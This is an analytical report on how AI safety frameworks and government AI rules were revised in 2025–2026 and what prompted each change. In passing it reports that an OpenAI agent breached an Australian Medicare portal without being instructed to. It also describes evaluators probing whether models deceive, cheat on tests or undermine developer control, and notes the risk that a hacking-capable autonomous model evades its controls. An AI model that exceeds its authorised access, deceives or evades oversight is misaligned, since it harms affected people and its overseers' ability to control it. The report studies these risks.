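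The day before the hearing, the AI Security Institute's leaders wrote to Burnham, warning that there is "no reliable evidence" that current techniques can keep more capable systems safe (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). They also cited the growing use of AI to build AI, including OpenAI's estimate that its research agents' usage in September was worth about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares.

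But Burnham already wanted a global AI deal before the recent news. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the plan on September 22, ten weeks before the hearing and seven weeks before Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The news probably made his warning more urgent and shifted its focus to self-improving AI, but it can't explain why he chose the G20.

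A cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions the week before is another possible cause. Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The attack has much less to do with self-improving AI, but it clearly led to his urgent review of government cyber defences. It may also explain a promised amendment to the cyber security bill, which will commit the government to reviewing whether the bill should cover government services.

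Burnham has not revived the postponed AI bill. Business Quarter reported in December that he wants international principles to come first, although in September a parliamentary committee had called for a bill. The British government talks about AI very differently than it did in 2025, but it has changed its legal requirements for developers much less.

### The EU's number

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act based its rules on how AI was used. Software that screened job applicants would face strict rules, for example, but spam filters would not. The proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do both tasks.

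National governments in the EU began discussing general-purpose AI systems in late 2021, and France suggested duties for them in May 2022. The Council of the EU, which represents those governments, adopted a position that covered such systems on December 6, 2022. ChatGPT often gets the credit for this change, but OpenAI had released it only six days earlier, too late to have shaped the Council's text.

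ChatGPT and GPT-4 had a clearer effect on the European Parliament. In April 2023, the lawmakers leading its work on the Act wrote in an open letter that AI was advancing faster and less predictably than policymakers had anticipated, and promised rules designed for the underlying models. Parliament voted for such rules in June. This is some of the best evidence of a capability surprise changing a law, because the lawmakers described both the surprise and their planned response before the vote.

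In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models, arguing that they would hold back European companies, and proposed codes of conduct instead. The final deal in December put light duties on developers of most general-purpose models and heavier ones on developers of models that pose "systemic risk". The second group must test their models, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

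The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold. If training compute grows 4.2-fold a year, as Anthropic estimated in 2025, a developer goes from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ in only about 19 months.

A fixed compute threshold also goes out of date as algorithms improve. Anthropic estimates that these improvements make training 2.8 times as efficient each year, or about 22 times over three years. At that rate, a developer could then match a model that once needed the threshold's 10²⁵ operations with less than a twentieth as many.

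DeepSeek's R1 was close to the best American models but would probably have fallen below the EU's training compute threshold. R1 was built on DeepSeek's V3 model with some further training. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text). A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for V3, a third of the EU threshold.

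The Act provides two ways to deal with such a case. The Commission can designate an individual model below the threshold, based on criteria such as its test results and number of users, and a panel of scientists can alert the Commission to such a model. The Commission can also change the threshold to reflect better algorithms or hardware, and the change takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within a few months. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it does not pose a systemic risk. The EU can therefore respond to a surprise without reopening the law, although someone must first identify the model.

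### The Digital Omnibus

The EU did amend the law in 2026, but for other reasons. The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, came into force on July 27, six days before the main duties for high-risk uses such as hiring software were due to begin. The National Law Review reported that month that the amendment postponed those duties by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, and the duties for AI built into products such as medical devices by a year, to August 2, 2028.

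When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. It also wanted to reduce the burden on European businesses, and more than 40 companies had asked that summer for a two-year pause. The failed forecast was about how fast standards bodies could work, and the delayed duties are separate from those for general-purpose models with systemic risk. The delay is therefore poor evidence of how the EU responds to more capable frontier models.

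The same amendment banned AI apps that make fake nude images of real people, starting on December 2, 2026. Lawmakers added the ban, which the Commission had not proposed, after users of xAI's Grok produced large numbers of sexualised images of women and children in the winter of 2025–26. The incident was hardly a capability surprise, since apps that did the same thing had existed since 2019, but Grok made the ability easy to use inside a large social network.

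### Australia and the Medicare portal

Australia moved away from binding AI rules and later returned to them. In September 2024 its government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, but the national plan it published in December 2025 left them out. The Australian Government (2026), in its reply to a Senate inquiry, still intended to use existing laws as the foundation for dealing with AI risks. In May 2026, after news of Mythos, the government told its agencies that they did not need the most advanced models to stay protected and should fix basic security problems, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*.

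In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI says the breach was unintentional and did not compromise private information. The company says it learned of the breach only in August, and it told the government in September.

On November 10 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory standards and a regulator that could impose large penalties. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) lists three main duties for frontier companies: allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and use, and notify the government quickly of incidents. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned after the breach. One was to consider a new offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to stop its model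 from doing harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) presents the regulator as a response to the breach, which is mostly right. But The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported in September that the government was already preparing AI laws for 2027 and had been calling for tighter regulation before the breach became public. The government was also in disputes over data centres and AI companies' use of copyrighted work. The breach gave it a reason to act on a different problem and probably made the rules tougher.

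The plan's rapid notification measure would address the months when the Australian government didn't know about the incident, and its proposed offence would address the difficulty of prosecuting a company whose software breaks into a system without being instructed to. Notification would address only part of the delay, because Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also found delays within the government.

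Albanese called the direct effects minor. Agencies already expected AI to make attacks faster, so the breach probably surprised them more because of how poorly a leading developer controlled and monitored its own agents than because of what AI could do.

### How strong is each link?

| Revision | Evidence for a capability surprise | Other causes | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reporting duty and Bletchley declaration, 2023 | Both followed GPT-4 within eight months and focused on the most capable models | British diplomacy; earlier US company promises | Probable |
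| EU rules for general-purpose models, 2023 | Leading lawmakers said progress was faster than anticipated | Governments had discussed such rules since 2021 | Strong for Parliament's stricter version |
| US repeal and action plan, 2025 | None | Election, competition with China, lobbying | None |
| UK institute's new name and delayed bill, 2025 | None | Relations with the US, copyright | None |
| US testing order, June 2026 | Almost entirely about hacking, soon after Mythos | Lobbying weakened the terms | Strong for the order, weak for its terms |
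| EU delay of high-risk duties, July 2026 | None | Late standards, business costs | None |
| Australian standards, November 2026 | Albanese cited the breach, and the duties fit it | Laws already planned for 2027 | Strong, but to an incident |
| Manchester Compact, November 2026 | Burnham said progress was faster than anyone expected | G20 deal already planned; new prime minister | Strong for the warning, weak for the plan |

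These ratings depend partly on what officials chose to say. Politicians who already want a new rule have good reason to call the latest model a shock, while those who want to drop a rule have little reason to mention models. Burnham's statement is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. The narrow focus of Trump's order is more convincing because it served no obvious political purpose.

The strength of the link is also a poor predictor of how much a government later required. Of the three capability surprises with a strong link, only the one in Europe has led to binding duties for developers. American companies can decline the government's tests, and the Manchester Compact is still a proposal.

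## How are revisions disclosed, and what does the law require?

California and the European Union require leading AI developers to disclose changes to certain safety documents, and New York will do so from January 1, 2027. None of the three requires developers to announce a change in advance or get permission for it. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their more ambitious promises in separate documents, which these rules mostly don't cover.

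### From press briefing to redline

A redline marks every change from the previous version, so readers can find even an edit that the company thinks is unimportant. Anthropic posted one in May 2025 with version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which amended a footnote to narrow the protection against insiders. Anthropic described the revision as minor on its website. Critics disputed the change, but the redline showed exactly what it was.

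In late May 2026, Anthropic's policy page listed redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but none for versions 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0. Readers therefore had to compare the major rewrites, 2.0 and 3.0, with earlier versions themselves. Version 2.1 was the only small revision without a redline, and it ended the promise to define the next safety level's tests in advance.

Anthropic had promised to record differences from the previous version of its policy in the changelog, but the entry for version 3.0 only calls it a comprehensive rewrite and links to a blog post explaining the company's reasoning. A reader who wants to know what happened to a particular promise still has to compare the two versions. A redline would have been close to useless because nearly every line would be marked, but a more detailed changelog entry could have helped.

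In April 2025, OpenAI disclosed changes to its safety framework through an announcement, a changelog with twelve items, and an interview that safety researcher Sandhini Agarwal gave for Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). She said the framework was meant to focus on catastrophic risks and was "not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI". An interview reaches people who will never read a changelog, and reporters can ask awkward questions, but only about changes they have noticed.

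The closest thing to advance notice came in August 2026, when OpenAI told reporters that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios. Outsiders learned of the rewrite while the old rules still applied, but without seeing a draft they could not object to any particular change.

| Revision | How the company disclosed it | What readers still had to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.1 | Website note, changelog | The website note left out the dropped promise |
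| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Website note, changelog, redline | How many employees the exclusion covered |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | Blog post, linked from the changelog | What became of individual promises |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Announcement, changelog, interview | Narrower duties on fine-tuning tests and outside audits |
| OpenAI, planned rewrite, August 2026 | Press briefing and announcement | The new wording |
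| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Changelog | The removal of the second misalignment level |

None of the published revisions in the table was completely silent, because each company released the new text. But the summaries, which are all that most people read, left out some changes.

### The missing fine-tuning test

In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised to test versions of its models that it had fine-tuned, or trained further, for particular kinds of misuse. Version 2 of the framework mentions such tests only as an example, for models whose weights the company plans to release.

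In Fortune's summary (2025), Steven Adler complained that the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. The summary is right about the old testing duty but describes the new framework too broadly. OpenAI may still have to reassess a model if it starts letting customers fine-tune it, or if a fine-tuned version proves unexpectedly capable. However, according to a footnote, a model fine-tuned from one below the High level will ordinarily need no additional safety measures.

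Neither the announcement nor any of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog mentions that the company narrowed this duty. The closest is the sixth item, where OpenAI promises "more detail on our capability elicitation approach", meaning how staff get the best performance out of a model during tests.

OpenAI could have defended the change in a sentence or two. If users can't fine-tune a model, testing it without fine-tuning may be a fair measure of what they can do with it. The defence is weaker if someone steals the weights, because the thief can fine-tune the model. Either way, OpenAI had promised in Seoul to explain changes to its approach publicly, and a reader probably could not have learned of this one from the changelog.

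Adler's overall view was milder than his most quoted line. He was happy to see the framework updated and pointed out that the work "wasn't strictly required". That was true in April 2025, before California passed its law.

### Who has to agree to a change?

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still propose changes and the board approves them. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust but does not need its agreement. Anthropic used to have to publish a new version before it took effect, but now it may publish it on the day it takes effect.

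The Trust has more power over some individual decisions than over the policy itself. Anthropic needs its approval to choose an outside reviewer, or to go ahead with a model when the case for doing so depends heavily on marginal risk. But the board could remove both powers from the policy by consulting the Trust, without its approval. The Trust also helps choose the board's members, which gives it some indirect influence.

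Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer proposes changes to the policy, decides what its ambiguous passages mean, and receives reports that the company has broken it. This gives one person a lot of power, which Anthropic partly offsets by letting staff report breaches to someone else and by sending any complaint about the officer to at least one board member. If the company confirms a breach that poses a material safety risk, it must tell the board and "may" tell the public.

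OpenAI gives its chief executive more control. The chief executive or a delegate decides on changes to the Preparedness Framework after the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the board can reverse the decision. The same process applies to decisions about models. The chief executive or delegate also appoints the group's members.

The 2023 framework had two checks on this process that version 2 does not mention. A team proposing a change had to submit the wording with a summary of the evidence for and against it, and OpenAI's leadership had to consult the board about appointments to the advisory group. The changelog describes the edits in this area only as clarifying the governance process. The evidence summary may be the greater loss, because the board could have checked a revision against it even if the public never saw it.

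Because Google DeepMind's current framework names no decision-makers, outsiders can't tell who approves a revision.

### Watching for edits from outside

Some outsiders compare versions of the policies themselves. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, keeps a public log of changes to AI companies' safety policies. In March 2025 it noticed that Anthropic had removed its 2023 voluntary commitments to the Biden White House from its website. Anthropic replied that it still stood by the commitments and would add a section showing how it was meeting them. The edit had not changed the company's promises, but readers could not tell that until somebody asked.

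The group also noted in May 2025 that xAI had missed its own deadline for finalizing its draft framework. A redline would not show this kind of failure, because missing a deadline doesn't change the text.

This kind of tracking takes few resources and evidently works for spotting changes such as a deleted promise to run a test. But it covers only public documents, so a watchdog can't use it to see that a company has stopped running a test it still promises.

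### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Such a company must publish a framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification" to the framework, it must publish the modified version and a justification within 30 days.

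A company can therefore weaken its framework first and explain why a month later. The law doesn't define "material", so the company makes the first judgement about which changes count. The law also sets no test for the justification, so a company could meet the requirement by truthfully writing that a safeguard was too expensive.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks from a company's models, how the company manages those risks, and whether it follows its framework. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue even for the smallest company covered, so bad publicity is probably the larger deterrent.

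New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with lawmakers. The bill they originally passed prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act drops this prohibition and largely follows California's law, including its rules on yearly reviews and material changes, but developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

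The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but following it is the simplest way for a developer to show compliance with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories must keep their frameworks at least "state-of-the-art" and give the European Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy of each update.

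| | California | New York, from January 2027 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the framework | Every year | Every year | Every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason to doubt it |
| Explanation of a change | Justification for material changes | Justification for material changes | Changelog for every update, saying how and why |
| Deadline | Publish within 30 days | Publish within 30 days | Send to the AI Office within five business days |
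| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |

European officials see more of a revision, and sooner, than Californians do. The European public may see less than Californians do, because signatories need only publish a summary, and only when that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The European requirement to stay state-of-the-art also gives officials grounds to object to the content of a revision, whereas California's law mainly ensures that people find out about it.

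### Why OpenAI has two frameworks

OpenAI names its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, as its framework under SB 53. The document is also the public summary of the fuller framework that the EU code requires. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law.

The two documents differ partly because the law defines catastrophe at a much lower level of harm than the Preparedness Framework does. The legal framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It would be awkward to write one set of thresholds for both.

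OpenAI also promises more openness about changes to the legal document than about changes to the Preparedness Framework. Its lawyers oversee the process, and the company presents material updates to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary. It then publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days. For the Preparedness Framework, which makes the more ambitious promises, OpenAI commits to a yearly review but not to a changelog, justification or deadline.

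Several of those promises appear only in the Preparedness Framework. The document OpenAI has designated under SB 53 does not include the halt in development at the Critical level, the three conditions in the competitor clause, or the specific duty to protect against misalignment before using a High cybersecurity model widely in-house. OpenAI could drop any of these without changing that document.

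Anthropic also describes its RSP as voluntary and handles SB 53 in a separate compliance framework, which it first published in December 2025. Two months later, it dropped the promise to pause from the RSP.

Companies have a good reason to keep two documents. California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, so a company with only one document would have a reason to remove every promise it might fail to keep. A separate voluntary document lets it aim higher than it can guarantee. But this doesn't justify weaker disclosure rules for the voluntary document. OpenAI could publish a changelog and its reasons for every change to the Preparedness Framework without making the promises in it any riskier.

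The separation also isn't complete, because SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers what a company tells people about its management of catastrophic risk, whichever document it is describing. If OpenAI falsely claimed to have followed the Preparedness Framework before releasing a model, it could still be liable. But it would not be liable for changing the framework if it described the new version accurately.

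### An alleged breach

An early dispute over SB 53 shows why it matters which document counts under the law. In February 2026, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI was treating as High in cybersecurity. The group argued that the Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misalignment for such a model and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

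OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It read the requirement as applying only to models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, and it did not think this model had shown that ability.

The disagreement comes from a table in the framework. In the column of required safeguards, OpenAI lists protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity, without mentioning autonomy. In the next column, which describes the risks, OpenAI writes that a model with hacking skills "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy could get around its controls.

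The watchdog's reading fits the wording better, because the requirement itself is not limited to autonomous models. OpenAI's reading explains why the requirement exists, but if the company meant to include that limit, it could have amended the text before the release. By relying on its interpretation, OpenAI avoided a revision that outsiders could have examined.

Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, so the Midas Project could not take the question to court. Three months later, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework, which omits the disputed requirement. The timing doesn't show that the dispute prompted the new framework, and OpenAI had other reasons to write a legal document. But anyone making the same complaint about a new model today would find it harder to show that OpenAI had breached the framework SB 53 requires it to follow.

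### Evaluators inside the companies

A watchdog could not have determined from public documents what safeguards OpenAI was using internally, though an evaluator with access to the company's systems might have. In September 2026, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman both promised to give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Companies that signed the White House's accord that month also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

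Anthropic announced the first arrangement on October 15. It gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and the use of internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Boero (*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto what they publish but can require them to redact certain sensitive information. Anthropic is also working, on more limited terms, with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

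How much the public learns depends heavily on those redactions. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's November study. But METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers could not check the redacted evidence, but they knew how much was missing, which is more than they can learn from most company changelogs.

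OpenAI has been more restrictive. Its principles for outside assessors, published in September, included time for the company to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay is normal for security flaws, because early publication would help attackers. It makes less sense for a finding that the company has broken its own policy, because nobody can exploit that.

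OpenAI's November pilot gives each of the four assessors a defined task. For example:

- Six people from Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will spend four months checking whether models try to undermine the company's control of them. They will look at training, testing and internal use. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the limits of the work publicly as an essential part of the deal.
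- Staff from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and attempts to cheat for a better score. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out what the team expects to publish and the conditions it will work under.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot does not meet the pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's September 12 statement. He hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access, which is still possible because Apollo Research's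 work alone will run into 2027.

If it doesn't, OpenAI will have weakened a safety commitment without revising any document. Altman's pledge was never part of the Preparedness Framework, so there is no old version to compare with a new one, no changelog to correct, and no board vote. California's 30-day rule wouldn't apply either.

Giving evaluators inside access could make it much harder for a company to quietly change its practice while keeping the wording of its commitments, depending on what the evaluators examine. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they try to verify or disprove each of a developer's specific safety claims. This approach would suit a claim such as "we test every frontier model before release", but not "we sufficiently minimize the risk", which the evaluator would first have to ask the company to explain. The paper also warns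 that the evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

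## What sets off revisions, and do they loosen or tighten commitments?

Developers rarely publish the forecasts behind their commitments, so a changelog seldom shows which forecast was wrong. Outside forecasters do publish theirs, and since early 2025 most have underestimated how fast AI would advance. Developers revised their commitments often in this period, but the timing of the revisions did not match the timing of the surprises.

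### What forecasters got wrong

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of predictions against results. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

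Todd's predictions were bolder than most but still underestimated AI progress. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. It reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

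Todd chose which predictions to check, and some were rough statements rather than formal forecasts. Most of them concern benchmarks or revenue. Forecasters did better on the economy, where they correctly expected little effect on growth or jobs so far. Some one-year forecasts were also accurate. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median prediction for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The one large error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where forecasters expected 62% and models reached 82%. The surprises that mattered most for policy in 2026, including Mythos and the Hugging Face breach, also involved hacking.

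METR measures progress by time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in November that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. METR's earlier long-run trend, one doubling every six to seven months, gives only three- or fourfold growth. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* attributes a similar acceleration on three of its four measures to reasoning models. Todd recalls that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last.

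The difference matters for any rule that uses fixed time intervals. When Anthropic extended its testing interval to six months in October 2024, the older trend implied that time horizons would roughly double between tests, whereas at the newer pace they would more than triple.

METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimate of any one model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, adds that equal proportional increases in the time horizon are not equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than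 from 30 minutes to five hours.

The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work. In a list of limitations that METR (2026) published in January, one of the original study's main authors noted that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer tasks than for software. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% success, extrapolations from METR's scale are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured on its own internal work. METR's November tests included some open-ended research tasks, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Safety thresholds mostly concern messy work like this, so a developer can't tell directly from METR's chart how close it is to a threshold.

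Considered opinion moves slowly, as one panel's forecasts show. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares answers from summer 2025 and spring 2026 about how much AI will matter by 2040, on a ten-point scale where credit cards score 7 and the rise of humans scores 10. The average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. About 11% of participants lowered their answer by more than a point.

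That question measures broad social impact, so a panellist could expect much faster technical progress and barely change their answer. The same survey's time-horizon forecast better shows how fast events moved. The median expert predicted that the longest time horizon at 80% success would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR measured Mythos at just over three hours on May 8, before the survey closed.

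### Did revisions follow the surprises?

In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. Within the next two months, Anthropic narrowed its protection against insiders and OpenAI rewrote its framework. By the time Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, in February 2026, the estimated time horizon was about 12 hours. Between April and July, Anthropic issued four more versions of its policy and Google issued one of its own. The revisions had stopped by November, when METR measured a time horizon of up to 27 hours on a harder set of tasks.

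Five kinds of events set off revisions, often in combination. Among companies, the most common is a model nearing or reaching a threshold. OpenAI rewrote its framework when it expected to have models at the High capability level soon, and Anthropic changed its insider rule eight days before first needing it. Mythos is a looser example, because its hacking skill prompted the US testing order but Anthropic had no threshold for hacking.

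A test can also stop being informative. Anthropic's biology results no longer showed whether its models were safe or dangerous, which was one reason for version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. METR had a similar problem with its software tests. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that AI models would reach a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Cotra thought this forecast was much too conservative, because METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). But METR had so few tasks hard enough for the model that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. A company with a threshold at 24 hours could have argued either that the model had crossed it or that it hadn't.

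Incidents set off OpenAI's two-week training pause and shaped Australia's planned standards. Politics and law explain Trump's repeal of Biden's order, the EU's delay, and the rush to publish frameworks before the Paris summit.

Revisions triggered by rivals' conduct are the hardest to find. Several frameworks have a competitor clause, but no company in this record has cited a named rival's dangerous release as its reason for a revision. Anthropic acted only on a forecast of what its rivals would do. Rivals' documents have influenced revisions more visibly. For example, OpenAI borrowed from Meta's criteria.

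A few revisions fit none of the five triggers. xAI had scheduled its own, and the reasons Google gave for its changes in September 2025 and April 2026 are too general to classify.

### Why dates cannot settle the cause

AI news is so frequent that almost any revision will come soon after some of it. If notable results arrived at random about once a month, nearly two-thirds of unrelated revisions would still fall in the month after one.

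Revisions also take time to draft, so an event shortly before one may not have prompted it. The trouble with Opus 4.6 came two weeks before version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, but a year after Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite. Conversely, a revision that seems to come before a surprise may be a response to it, because a company knows about its next model months before the public does.

Dated drafts would be the best evidence of what set off a revision. If the disputed wording was in a draft before the event, the event did not inspire it, and if it first appeared a week later, the case that the event prompted it is much stronger. The memo asking the board to approve the change would also help, especially if it set out the test results and forecasts available at the time and the alternatives staff had rejected. OpenAI's 2023 framework required something like this for every proposed change,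 though only internally.

Even these papers might leave room for argument. METR saw a great deal of private evidence about Anthropic's research in October 2026 and reported that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain about it.

### Grading the documents

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, has tried to measure which way frameworks are moving by scoring them on 65 criteria. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), a framework gets 0% on a criterion if it never mentions the principle, and 100% for exemplary measures. In July 2025 SaferAI gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had scored higher in October 2024. Their frameworks became looser in several respects around that time, but stricter grading would also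 have lowered their scores.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) covers 12 companies, with scores from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic and a median of 18%. The two results for Anthropic nearly match, but the study also used 65 criteria and followed earlier work by Campos, who founded SaferAI, and colleagues, so any flaw in that approach would probably affect both.

The Future of Life Institute asks experts to grade companies in six domains, and frameworks are only one of them. In the July edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025), Anthropic scored 2.64 out of 4, OpenAI 2.10 and Google DeepMind 1.76. A year later they scored 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI fell from a D to an F.

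Anthropic's score therefore barely moved in the year it gave up its promise to pause. If the six domains count equally, losing a full grade for its framework would have lowered its overall score by only 0.17 points, which a small gain elsewhere could offset. OpenAI's score improved without any revision to its Preparedness Framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) credits OpenAI's lead in risk assessment to a broader set of tests and more varied outside testing, so scores reflect what companies do as well as what their policies say. The index also goes out of date quickly. For the December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on November 8 and missed new models from four leading developers. It concluded that companies' safety commitments still lagged far behind their ambitions for capability.

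Simpler comparisons record whether a framework contains a given element, so they are poor at detecting whether a revision loosens or tightens commitments. METR's December 2025 comparison lists Google among the nine developers that address how often they test, although Google had by then replaced its fixed intervals with vaguer wording. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025) likewise finds that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind share the same "bones", which would still be true if every number in all three became less demanding.

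Scoring companies on their policy documents can also reward the wrong behaviour. Stein-Perlman says OpenAI never held the outside audits it promised in 2023. If so, deleting the promise would lower OpenAI's score without changing what it does, and a company that left an unkept promise in its policy would score higher. Anthropic would get no credit for holding back Mythos, because its policy didn't require it to.

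### Sixteen revisions on six dimensions

The table compares companies and governments on the same six dimensions. A dash means no clear change. The triggers are judgements based on the public record.

| Revision | Likely trigger | Height of threshold | Safeguards | Range | Evidence | Discretion | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Tests | Looser | Looser | Looser | Mixed | Looser | Tighter |
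| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | Threshold | – | Tighter | – | – | Looser | Looser |
| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | Threshold | – | Looser | – | – | – | – |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Threshold, tests, expected rivals, politics | Looser | Looser | Mixed | – | Looser | Tighter |
| Anthropic 3.1 and 3.2, April 2026 | Unclear | Mixed | – | – | Tighter | Looser | – |
| Anthropic 3.3, May 2026 | Unclear | Mixed | – | – | – | Tighter | – |
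| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | Threshold | Looser | – | – | – | – | Tighter |
| OpenAI version 2, April 2025 | Threshold, expected rivals | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Looser | Looser |
| Google 2.0, February 2025 | Politics | – | Tighter | Mixed | Looser | Looser | – |
| Google 3.0, September 2025 | Unclear | Looser | – | Mixed | – | Looser | – |
| Google 3.1, April 2026 | Unclear | Tighter | Tighter | – | – | Looser | – |
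| xAI, August 2025 | Scheduled | – | – | – | Tighter | Tighter | – |
| US repeal, January 2025 | Politics | – | – | – | – | Looser | Looser |
| US testing order, June 2026 | Threshold (Mythos) | – | – | – | – | – | Tighter |
| EU Digital Omnibus, July 2026 | Law, incident | – | – | Mixed | – | – | – |
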